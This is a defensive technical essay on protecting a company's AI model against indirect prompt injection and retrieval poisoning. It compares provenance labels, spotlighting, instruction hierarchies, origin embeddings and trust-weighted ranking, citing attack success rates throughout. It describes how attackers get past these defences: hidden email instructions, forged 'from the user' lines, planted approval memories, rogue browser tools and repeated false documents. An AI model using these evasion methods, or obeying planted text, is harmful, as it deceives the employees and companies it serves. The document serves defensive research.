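A computer-checked proof shows that the estimate doesn't understate the true flow, but only for small changes around one prompt and under some assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves. An attacker can replace the entire passage, which is a larger change than the proof covers.

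The cost of being less conservative is the same as with MemLineage's weights: an estimator that misses an email's influence labels the attacker's payment trusted, and the check lets it through. If the estimator caught 99% of attempts and its misses were independent, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of getting at least one through. I would use these estimates to show an employee which passage led to a request, or to relax the rules for actions that are easy to undo. For payments, the company should keep the conservative label.

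### Endorsing data or approving actions

When a policy blocks something the employee wants, a person can make an exception by approving the single tool call or by endorsing a piece of content. Endorsement raises the content's label, so later calls based on it can pass the check.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each of which needs a consequential action. Once the assistant has read the email, the employee would have to approve ten separate calls. If the employee endorses the email first, the assistant can do all ten tasks without asking again. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and can request either approval of a call or endorsement of content. It can also use the policies to plan its actions and avoid opening hidden text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, it reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES, and it completed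 up to 9% more tasks when it couldn't ask at all.

Kolluri and colleagues measured this without attacks and assumed that the user would say yes. If a stranger had added an eleventh item to the email in hidden text, the employee would see ten sensible items in the mail program and endorse the email, and the assistant would carry out all eleven. Separate approvals would show the extra payment as its own request, although an employee who had just approved ten others might not read it closely.

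The employee should therefore see the text the model will receive, as with reviewed web pages. The endorsement should also be narrower than Prudentia's, which relabels the content as trusted for any later action. If the employee endorses the list only for creating calendar entries and updating tickets, the hidden payment still fails the check.

Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether the assistant may release such data depends heavily on the situation, so the user has to approve each call that would release it.

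## Showing labels to the model

A check on tool calls acts only after the model has requested one. A developer can also try to prevent the request by showing the model the source of each piece of text. This is much less work than writing policies for every tool, which FIDES and CaMeL require. It may also help when there is no tool call for a policy to block, for example when a planted sentence makes the assistant recommend the wrong supplier.

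A visible label helps only to the extent that the model acts on it. In simple tests, some current models follow labels almost perfectly and others barely respond to them. Spotlighting, the best-known way of showing labels, was far less effective once attackers adapted to it.

### Three ways to mark a sentence

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a 2024 paper by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, describes three forms of spotlighting. Usually, software marks or transforms the retrieved text before it enters the prompt. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey instructions in marked text. Here is how spotlighting changes a harmless line from a freight supplier's email, "The truck leaves at noon."

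| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | «The truck leaves at noon.» |
| Datamarking | The^truck^leaves^at^noon. |
| Encoding (here base64) | VGhlIHRydWNrIGxlYXZlcyBhdCBub29uLg== |

Delimiters mark only the start and end of an email. An attacker who learns which symbols the company uses can put them in the email, and the model may then misjudge where it ends. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout the text, so every part is marked as coming from outside. The software should use a character that never appears in ordinary text, and Hines and colleagues suggest one from a range that Unicode reserves for private use. Encoding keeps the email from looking like sentences until the model decodes it, so this method requires a model that is good at decoding.

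To test the three forms, they generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a particular keyword. Three early GPT models then summarised the documents or answered questions about them. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote summaries, more than half of the attacks succeeded, and telling it to ignore such instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%.

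The paper's headline result, a fall from over 50% to below 2%, therefore matches the results for encoding better than those for datamarking, at least on this model. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was bad at decoding, and its ordinary work suffered so much that Hines and colleagues advise against using encoding with models of that generation. GPT-4 decoded well, but it already tended to be the least vulnerable of the three. They recommend that everyone use at least datamarking, and that encoding be used with the most capable models.

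These results come from models that are now long out of date, and the planted instructions were variations on one simple request that was not designed to get around the marking.

### Spotlighting against attackers who adapt

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) tested datamarking on Gemini 2.0. In the scenario used to compare defences, the user asked for a summary of a calendar invitation in a conversation that contained their passport number. An attack succeeded if text in the invitation made the model write the number into the shared calendar event. Three automated attackers developed their texts against an undefended model, then against the model with each defence switched on. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three, in percent.

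| What the model was shown | Attacks developed without the defence | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97–100 | – |
| An explanation of injection with examples, before the invitation | 34–68 | 60–98 |
| Datamarking | 13–75 | 65–82 |
| A warning, after the invitation | 0–6 | 0–11 |

The warning did best of these by a wide margin, and Google DeepMind's researchers attribute this mainly to its position after the outside text. But the warning also named the attacker's goal, because it told the model not to expose private information. The researchers expect that it fits this simple one-step attack too closely, and an assistant with the same warning might refuse to send a passport number to a travel agent even when an employee wants it to.

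In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting with delimiters on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks, but rose above 95% with an automated search that kept revising the attack based on the results. They also ran a public competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting. These were the same kinds of attacks that worked without spotlighting, so attackers apparently needed no special technique to get past the marking.

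Neither team describes a test of encoding, so that form might hold up better.

Both the 1% and the 95% are relevant to a company mailbox, because a fraudster might send one fixed text to thousands of companies, much like the benchmark's attacks, or an attacker might see what happened and try again, much like the automated search. Outsiders usually can't see how the company's assistant reacted to an email, but if the assistant is a commercial product, they can buy a copy and practise on it. That needn't cost much, since Google DeepMind's researchers spent less than $10 building a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

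Spotlighting remains in use because it requires few resources and stops some careless attacks. Microsoft includes it in a general description of how it defends its products. Some agent software applies the same idea to messages from other agents. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports that the agent program hermes labels these messages as untrusted and explains the label in its system prompt, while OpenClaw, a similar program, accepts them without a label.

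### Training models to rank their sources

Visible labels should work better if the model has been trained to use them. OpenAI researchers introduced one such training method, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. The model learns to follow the instruction from the higher-ranking role when two instructions conflict.

OpenAI's Model Spec uses a finer ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts five levels of authority in it: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Tool outputs and quoted text fall outside these levels because the Model Spec gives them no authority by default. This is stricter than ranking them last, because a model that only ranks instructions may still follow the lowest one if nothing above contradicts it. For example, a stranger's request to forward an invoice rarely contradicts anything the employee has said.

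Training helps, but like spotlighting, it is less effective against attackers who adapt to it. For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind's researchers generated thousands of successful attacks on realistic conversations and trained the model on replies that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When the researchers let the attackers adapt to the new model, the strongest one still succeeded 53.6% of the time through email and 94.6% through the calendar, a tool they had kept out of the training data. They note that without this second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Adding the warning to the trained model cut the calendar figure to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 with the warning.

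Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train models against injection. They concluded that none of the 12 was robust.

Newer models resist the old fixed attacks better, but McCauley and colleagues' tests showed that models still differ considerably in how they treat tool results.

### Giving each instruction a rank

Roles are also too coarse for the company assistant. A finance page, an email from Marta and a random web page all reach the model as tool results, so the role alone doesn't distinguish them.

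Zhang, Li and colleagues wrap each instruction in a numbered tag and tell the model to follow the one with the lowest number when instructions conflict. Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In a typical coding task, the model has to write a working program while obeying 12 tagged style rules, some of which contradict each other, such as indenting with tabs and indenting with two spaces.

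Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, such as tests of keeping the system prompt secret.

These scores make the models look worse than they are, because a task counts as passed only if the model follows every winning instruction. A coding task has six winning style rules on average. If a model followed each one 87% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all six in only

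0.87⁶ ≈ 43%

of tasks. The models were also from early 2026, and more reasoning sometimes helped a lot: GPT-5.4 rose from 15.5% to 60.9% on the coding tasks between the lowest and highest settings. Current models may well do better.

The effect of notation is more worrying for anyone who writes labels. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores that put the instructions in the same order, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 percentage points on the coding tasks, while two other models improved. Shifting the scores by up to three points while keeping the same order changed the outcome on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks, though some of that could be ordinary variation between runs.

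The benchmark also contains no attackers. The tags are ordinary text, and Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could put a high-priority tag on a malicious instruction. A company that keeps detailed labels, such as sets of writers, should therefore compare them in software and show the model only a simple result, such as whether a passage may direct the current task.

### Feeding in the origin separately from the words

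All the marks so far are tokens, just like the text they describe. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the model a separate input for the source. The application assigns every token a number r: 0 for the operator's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user's words and permitted data, and 3 for untrusted content. The model has a learned vector for each number and adds it to the token's usual vector:

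input = token vector + α × origin vector

Here α is a learned number that keeps the origin from fading as the model processes the text.

The more important change is to attention, the calculation that sets how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In an ordinary model, the score for token i drawing on token j depends on two vectors computed from their content, qᵢ and kⱼ, whose length is d. The new model adds a term that depends only on where the two tokens came from:

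score = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Training starts with B at a large negative value, −δ, wherever the model's or the user's tokens would attend to untrusted ones, and at zero everywhere else. Because the model takes the exponential of each score, subtracting δ multiplies the untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With δ = 5, the factor is about 0.007. The application sets r, so an attacker can't change it by rewording an email.

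In tests on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, attacks from three collections that the training hadn't covered succeeded 17–24% of the time without a defence. The new design cut that rate to at most 0.03%, compared with 0.3–8.6% for the same training without the architectural changes. Attackers with full access to the model's internals succeeded less than 2% of the time, down from about 50%. Switching off B in the finished model raised the rate on the three collections to 68–90%, so nearly all the protection came from that term. On ordinary prompts, a judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's 48.8% of the time, close to a tie.

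These numbers are excellent, but they come from an easier problem than the company's. In Zhang, Huang and Gu's training examples, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, and the document around it counted as permitted. A company that knew which sentence a stranger had planted could delete it. In a real mailbox, the whole email would get the number 3, and the model would make little use of the invoice it was supposed to summarise. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate text in the untrusted category along with attacks. Their test of general ability used ordinary user prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the model summarises an outsider's email.

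The design could suit a long wiki page that contains one pasted complaint, if the software labels passages separately and the task doesn't need the complaint. But it requires changing the model, so a company that uses GPT or Claude through an API would have to wait for the vendor to add it.

### Six models with and without enforcement

Motwani's November 2026 study also compared visible labels with enforced ones on the saved notes of a simulated back-office assistant. The assistant's tasks involved 20 invented companies. To pay an invoice or send a report, it needed a detail such as an account number or a billing contact.

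Each run lasted 60 sessions. The user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 genuine details appeared only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Outside documents also contained 30 planted items of three kinds: a standing instruction to copy material to an outside address, a false value that contradicted the user's, or a false value for something the user had never mentioned. Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user made a request that depended on the same detail. Five runs gave 150 planted items per model.

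Every model ran under three conditions. In the first, notes carried no record of their source. In the second, the model saw a trust label and the source beside each note, but nothing stopped it from using untrusted notes. In the third, software enforced the labels. An untrusted note couldn't start an action, and the user had to see the source of any untrusted value and confirm the value before the assistant could act on it. The table shows the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

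| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Much of the variation in the first column arose when the models took notes. Llama saved every planted item, while Haiku saved 6%.

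The models' choices explain the second column. All six used the label to choose between two notes, but only some took it as a reason not to act. When a trusted and an untrusted note were both available and the model used one, it picked the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted notes were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user instead of acting in all 566 cases, while Terra acted in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

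Every attack that succeeded against Llama under enforcement went through the confirmation step. The simulated user approved a planted value one time in ten. When Motwani raised this to one time in two, 15% of the planted items succeeded. None succeeded when the user never approved a planted value. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never triggered a confirmation, so the user's approval rate could not affect their results.

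Enforcement made the assistant less convenient. With no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89–100% when there was no defence. The identical figures come from the design of the test. Each of the 15 genuine outside details cost one exchange with the user, the first time the assistant needed it for an action, and a run had 105 requests that could be scored this way:

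1 − 15/105 ≈ 86%

After that exchange, the detail counted as the user's own. The burden therefore grows with the number of outside facts the assistant relies on, so a company that pays the same suppliers every month would soon stop noticing it.

Visible labels without enforcement gave 70–93%, with the careful models at the bottom of that range. This part of the comparison slightly disadvantages visible labels, because only the enforced version kept trusted and untrusted notes apart during merging. Keeping them apart prevents repeated questions, and a developer could do it without enforcing anything else.

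### How far to trust those results

The planted texts were fixed templates that nobody adapted to the labels. The zeros in the "labels shown" column may therefore not hold against adapted attacks, which raised a similar success rate from 1% to above 95% in the AgentDojo tests. Even against the same templates, zero successes in 150 independent attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2%, and these attempts weren't fully independent because the runs shared documents. The zeros under enforcement are more reliable because the software's rules don't depend on wording, so an attacker would have to persuade the person who confirms the action.

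Motwani's user was also simulated and always supplied the right account number immediately. A real employee might not know it, or might look it up in the same malicious email and give the assistant the attacker's number. The tasks were also synthetic, and the software found notes by exact topic, whereas real memory systems search by similarity, which gives attackers more opportunities.

Other research from 2026 is also mixed. According to Motwani, Zhan and colleagues found that visible labels cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent across seven models, while a smaller study by Kwon found that an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection. The six-model results suggest that both could be right about the models they tested. A company can't tell from a label whether it will work on its model, and the next model update could change whether it does.

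### Wording, memories and forged labels

In *The Envelope Layer*, Han varied the wording of labels on messages that one AI agent sends to another. The attacker asked the receiving agent to add a malicious tool. A weak label stated only that the message came from another agent. A strong label identified the sender and marked the message as untrusted, and the system prompt explained the label. In another condition, the attacker included one line in the message claiming that it came directly from the user.

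The table gives the breach rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model failed to refuse. The agent program sometimes blocked the next step, so a breach didn't always lead to stolen data. Each figure covers 100 attempts, 20 with each of five Chinese models.

| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, attacker's message claims to be from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
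| Claude Code | 74 | 42 | 13 | 52 |
| OpenClaw | 84 | 69 | 28 | 23 |
| hermes | – | 72 | 34 | 52 |

The wording of the label made a large difference. But with Claude Code, one forged line raised the breach rate under the strong label from 13% to 52%, about the same as under the weak label with the same forgery (49%). The rise was 75 percentage points with one of the five models and zero with another. None of the five was Anthropic's, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Code with Claude. With OpenClaw, the forgery had no clear effect under the strong label, and Han can't say which feature of the program is responsible.

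Forgery works because the forged claim and the real label are both text in the same prompt. Software can remove lines that imitate its own labels before they reach the model, but it can't detect every way of writing "this is from your user" in plain language.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, examined which part of a label makes it effective. The attacker had already installed a malicious tool, which the agent might call in response to an ordinary user request. The label contained instructions to inspect the tool's code first and not to call the tool if the agent couldn't read the code. This cut the breach rate from 90.6% to 9.4%. Placeholder text of the same length had almost no effect, and a short label with only a question about the tool's origin was much less effective than the full label.

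This suggests that the company assistant needs more than "source: external" above Marta's email. A better label would include instructions to take facts from the email without carrying out requests in it, and to ask the employee if the task seems to require carrying one out.

Other text in the prompt can cancel the effect of a good label. When Han planted a memory claiming that the user had already approved the tool, the breach rate rose from 9.4% to 61.7%. Placing a warning before the memory that past records were unverified lowered the rate to 4.4%. Memories therefore need visible labels as much as emails do, especially memories that record someone's approval.

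The evidence on whether a label's position matters is mixed. In Han's tests, the direction of the label's effect was the same in the system prompt, the tool description and the user's message. The Gemini warning, placed after the outside text, worked much better than the explanation placed before it, but the two texts also differed in content, so position may matter less than that comparison suggests. A developer can find out which position works better for a particular model by testing the same label before and after the outside text.

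### When the label answers the wrong question

A model can also accept a label and still be misled. WebMCP is a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to an AI agent in the browser. An advertising script on a shop's page can register a tool beside the shop's own checkout tool. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had the browser attach a trust label to each tool and tested the labels alone. Of 80 attacks hidden in tool descriptions, 71 succeeded with labels and 69 with no defence. Of 80 hidden in the tools' results, 38 succeeded with labels and 42 with no defence.

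The browser trusted any tool with a valid credential, but it gave one to every script on the page that registered a tool, including the attacker's, so malicious tools passed as trusted. The labels also failed for tool results, because the browser created each label when the tool was registered, before the planted text existed. This repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of trusting a whole domain, and neither a better model nor stricter enforcement would correct it.

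Adding a second model that read the descriptions and results but couldn't call tools reduced the successes to 0 and 2 out of 80. However, an attacker who knew that model's instructions got past it with 15 of 16 attacks hidden in descriptions.

### When a visible label is enough

For the company assistant, a visible label is enough when the worst outcome is a bad answer or draft that an employee will read before anything happens. If the assistant summarises one person's morning mail and cannot send anything out, a planted sentence might mislead that person, but the software has no consequential action to block. A label with instructions for handling outside text is then a reasonable defence, provided that the developer has tested it with the model in use and retests it whenever the model changes. The summary should still list its sources so that the employee can see, for example, that a new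 bank account number came from an email.

As EchoLeak showed, "no way to send anything out" has to include web addresses that load automatically.

Software has to enforce the label when the assistant can make payments, send mail outside the company, change supplier records or release private data. The AgentDojo and Gemini results are enough to rule out relying on the model for these actions, because an attacker can test many texts beforehand and needs only one that works. This holds even if the model scores well on a fixed set of attacks or has behaved well so far.

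For actions that are easy to undo, such as changing a ticket's priority, a company might decide that a visible label and a log of changes are enough protection. That is more reasonable with a model like Sonnet 5.5, which never acted on an untrusted note in Motwani's tests, than with Llama 4 Maverick, which ignored the label almost every time it had no other cue.

When software enforces the labels, showing them to the model is also worthwhile. With labels both visible and enforced, Llama produced about ten confirmation requests per 100 tasks when there was no attack. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku produced none because they asked the user for the detail instead. An open question takes the user longer to answer than a confirmation request, but it doesn't present an attacker's account number for approval.

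## Using source labels to rank or drop documents

A system can also use labels before the model reads anything. The company assistant's search tool may find 50 passages that match a question when the prompt has room for only five. When it chooses among them, it can use the labels to leave out untrusted passages (filtering) or move them down the list (down-ranking). Both methods take little compute and work with any model, but how much they help depends on what the attacker has planted.

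### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

Suppose the wiki lists a 30-day limit for returns, and a customer writes in a ticket that the limit is 90 days. The ticket contains no instruction, so it does harm only if the assistant relies on the 90-day figure. That depends partly on whether the wiki page is also in the prompt and on how many other passages repeat the figure. Down-ranking the ticket can help because it makes the wiki page more likely to enter the prompt ahead of it.

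Down-ranking defends against falsehoods, but it stops an instruction only when it pushes the passage out of the prompt. If an instruction to forward the employee's mail moves from first place to fifth, it is still in the prompt, and the model can follow it without weighing it against other passages. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single retrieved email made a system running on GPT-4o send out secret login keys in over 80% of attempts.

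An attack can fail even when the agent retrieves the planted falsehood. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), agents retrieved planted memories 82.3% of the time, but the attacks succeeded in 45–49% of cases, depending on the agent software.

### TriShieldRAG's score

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, combine the source label with other signals. Their system first blocks documents that look suspicious, then scores the remaining retrieved documents for trust, and finally has three language models vote on the answer. The trust score is

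trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × agreement + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1.0 for a source on the trusted list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for one marked bad. Agreement measures how much of the document's wording also appears in the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the search tool's own score. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

| Document | Provenance | Agreement | Relevance | Score | Result |
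|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked bad, agrees with the others | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.47 | Stays |
| Correctly marked bad, agrees less | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | Dropped |
| Wrongly marked trusted, otherwise worthless | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Stays |

In the top row, the source is labeled as bad, but the system still keeps the document. At a relevance of 0.9, a document from a bad source needs an agreement of only about 0.36 to be kept, while the genuine documents in the tests averaged between 0.52 and 0.66. An attacker can raise relevance by writing about a likely question and raise agreement by planting several documents that repeat one another.

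The bottom row shows the reverse problem. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a correctly labelled trusted document can never be dropped, since its provenance alone adds 0.45 to its score. The same is true of a document labelled trusted by mistake. A document from an unknown source stays if its relevance is 0.625 or more, even if it agrees with nothing else. An attacker gains 0.18 points by using an unknown source instead of a known bad one.

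All of this follows from adding the signals together, which lets a high value in one make up for a low value in another. That is reasonable when nobody is manipulating the signals. If a label determines whether the assistant may use a document at all, the software should check it before calculating any score.

### How TriShieldRAG performed

Mohanty and colleagues tested the system with 100 questions from each of two standard collections, planting five false documents per question. They took the documents from an earlier published attack, which puts the exact question into each one. They repeated the test with an adapted version of the attack that left the question out. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

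| Questions | Planted documents | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79 | 1 |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56 | 62 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86 | 85 |

On Natural Questions, almost all of the drop from 79% to 1% came from the first stage, which checks whether a document contains the exact question. That stage blocked none of the 500 adapted documents, so any protection against them had to come from the trust score and the vote.

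The trust score failed even though every planted document was correctly marked bad. Mohanty and colleagues concede that such accurate labelling was unrealistic, because a company that could already identify the attacker's documents wouldn't need the rest of the system. The false documents resembled one another more than the genuine ones did. On Natural Questions, agreement began to favour the false documents once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set, well short of the majority the researchers had expected an attacker to need. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on a third collection.

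The vote then made results worse on Natural Questions. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted third of the documents, which by then tended to include the genuine ones. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. When all five retrieved documents were false, the models' average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

Other near-perfect results deserve the same suspicion. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of such defences and found that at least eight, including TriShieldRAG's, used planted documents containing the target question. Twelve didn't report how often the filter blocked genuine documents at the setting it would use in practice. When they removed the question from the original attack's documents, the search still retrieved 93% of them, but the share that another filter,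 RAGuard, missed rose from 19% to 76%.

### When the evidence is untrusted

*Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi's August 2026 study, measures the drawbacks of source-weighted ranking as well as what it stops. The study tests Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops, on 120 questions about a user's past conversations. Each question has its own history of roughly 250 exchanges.

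For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a plausible wrong answer, for example that the user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the total and cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis screens the text of everything it stores. This screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the false memories, because a filter would need the correct answer to tell a false number from a true one.

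That left the ranking, which adds a weighted trust value to a weighted similarity score. The false memories were all correctly labelled untrusted, with a trust value of 0, compared with 0.7 for the genuine conversations. If nothing else differs, an untrusted memory outranks a genuine one when its lead in similarity is greater than

(trust weight × 0.7) / similarity weight

With the default weights, the required lead is 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories were phrased like the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so the default weights had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the required lead to 0.544. The table shows what this did to accuracy, in percent, when different memories were untrusted.

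| Untrusted memories | Source weighting off | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false ones | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| The false ones and some genuine ones that don't hold the answer | 31.7 | 70.0 |
| The genuine ones that hold the answer, with no attack | 85.8 | 4.2 |

The 70.0% makes the result look better than it is, because the higher weight also removed genuine memories that were only distractions. In the last test, no memory that held an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions. Still, 96% of the model's answers were some form of "I don't know", which is better than a confident wrong answer.

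Much of the company assistant's work resembles the case in the last row. If an employee asks what Marta's email said about Friday's delivery, the only evidence is that email, which came from an outsider. Few companies would have all their evidence in untrusted sources, but Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with 10% of its evidence in untrusted memories would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. This could happen without an attacker, since a cautious label on a useful source would be enough to keep it from being used.

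### A quota for untrusted text

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight works for this kind of score with the similarities measured, because a weight large enough to beat the attacker also shuts out honest untrusted text. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota that would cap the share of the retrieved context that untrusted memories can fill. An attacker couldn't get past the cap by writing more relevant text, and a useful outside email could still enter the context.

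Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested the quota, and judging by the study's numbers, the cap would be hard to set. The search returned 15 memories per question, of which three (20%) were false. A cap of three would have let them all in. A cap of one would have kept out two of them, but in the test where the answers were untrusted, it would also have cut the untrusted memories in the prompt from an average of nearly eight to one. That would probably have led to worse answers on questions that need several pieces of evidence.

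Mohanty and colleagues suggest a different quota, also untested, to keep most of the retrieved documents from coming from one source. It seems to better suit labels that record who wrote each document, because five emails from one supplier could then take up a single place. They also suggest filtering by source before calculating agreement, so that documents already marked bad can't support one another.

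### Multiplying by a reliability prior

A score can also multiply similarity by the label instead of adding the two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give each type of source a reliability prior, a number for how far to believe it before reading it:

score = similarity × prior

The priors range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. An AI-generated page would need more than three times the similarity of a peer-reviewed one to outrank it. Trusted sources have no minimum score, so an irrelevant document from a government site scores close to zero.

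The researchers tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which contained false medical claims. They ran ten queries that each returned five documents. Among the 50 results, the number of relevant documents rose from 24 to 36. The number of documents with false claims fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two queries. Because there were so few queries, the researchers did no significance test and call the results exploratory.

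The test also relied on the false documents having accurate labels. False documents with more respectable labels were harder to suppress. An unlabelled document gets a prior of 0.35, slightly higher than one labelled as AI-generated, so hiding the source brings another small advantage. These priors rate reliability rather than integrity, so a high prior for government pages would also apply to a public comment posted on one of them.

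*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the source much less weight. The system breaks retrieved passages into claims and favours those that other sources support, with the domain's reputation as a minor factor. If the claims contradict one another too much, the model answers from its own knowledge. When half the passages contained errors, MIRAGE raised GPT-4o-mini's average factuality score from 54 to 83. But the researchers corrupted each passage separately, so the errors were unlikely to match, whereas TriShieldRAG's attacker repeated the same falsehood. Answering from the model's own knowledge also wouldn't help with the company's returns policy, which the model has probably never seen.

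### Filtering leaves gaps too

Filtering avoids the problems of weights because an excluded document stays out however relevant it is. But the filter has to cover every copy of the text. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a filter on a system that answers questions about UK building rules. The filter removed passages that came from documents not on an approved list. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean documents, but a variant that handled the system's knowledge graph differently lost 32 percentage points.

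He then left a genuine amendment off the list. The filter blocked its passages, but in 14 of 16 cases its wording still reached the model through descriptions in the graph. The system had built these descriptions from the documents and stored them without recording their source. Planted text reached the model the same way. The approved list therefore has to apply before indexing, and somebody has to keep it current, because the filter can't distinguish a new amendment from a forgery.

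A model that decides what to drop can make mistakes. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) had a model judge retrieved memories without seeing their sources, when no attack was under way. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 sampled drops found nothing in the text to justify 48 of them. Accuracy didn't measurably change, so the lost memories may not have mattered much for these questions.

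### When to filter, down-rank or admit

Filtering makes sense when a task doesn't need untrusted text. If the assistant is looking up a supplier's bank account to prepare a payment, it can search only the supplier records and the finance section, so no email can supply a false number or an instruction. The restriction should apply only to that task, because the assistant still needs the mailbox for other questions. GitHub's filter is similar in that each workflow can have its own minimum level.

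Down-ranking suits questions that several sources could answer and where a wrong answer would do little harm. For a question about the returns policy, the wiki page should come first, but a ticket is better than no answer if the wiki has nothing on the subject. A deployer can avoid choosing a weight by searching trusted sources first and the others only when that search finds nothing useful. Down-ranking doesn't protect against instructions in a ticket, because the ticket may still end up in the prompt.

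If the employee asked about the untrusted text itself, the assistant can't drop it, so protection has to come from limiting what the assistant may do after reading it. Those limits don't stop it from repeating a false statement, so the answer should name the source. Similarly, Zhou, Qian and colleagues recommend keeping useful evidence from pages whose publisher has a stake in the question and disclosing that stake beside the claim. In their audit, excluding every page that scored 0.50 or more for such a stake would have left only 62% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages weighted more heavily. They haven't tested whether disclosure improves the answers, but for a question about Marta's email, "according to the supplier's email" at least tells the employee whose claim the assistant is repeating.

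## What wrong labels cost and how to find them

Blocking, visible warnings and filtering all depend on the label, and in a company with several connectors and thousands of wiki pages, some labels will be wrong. If the software marks a stranger's text as trusted, every later check lets it through. If it marks a colleague's text as untrusted, the assistant refuses legitimate work or asks someone to approve it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes the same two kinds of error in tool labels: calling a dangerous tool harmless may let it bypass a permission rule, while calling a harmless one dangerous usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block.

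### One mistake in each direction

Suppose nobody at the example company has noticed the connector that copies customer feedback onto the wiki's product pages, and the software labels the whole wiki trusted. A stranger writes in the feedback form that a product's distributor has a new email address for orders, at a domain the stranger owns. Weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to send the confidential price list to the distributor named on the product page. The conversation stays trusted after the assistant reads the page, so the trusted-action rule allows the email to the stranger's domain.

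The check applied the policy correctly to a wrong label, and it will do the same for the next stranger. The error is also hard to notice afterwards. According to Microsoft's documentation, the FIDES audit log records calls that the policy blocked or sent for approval, and this email was neither. Showing the model the label would probably make things worse, because a model that favors trusted notes, as the models in Motwani's tests did, could choose the planted address over the genuine one in an untrusted email.

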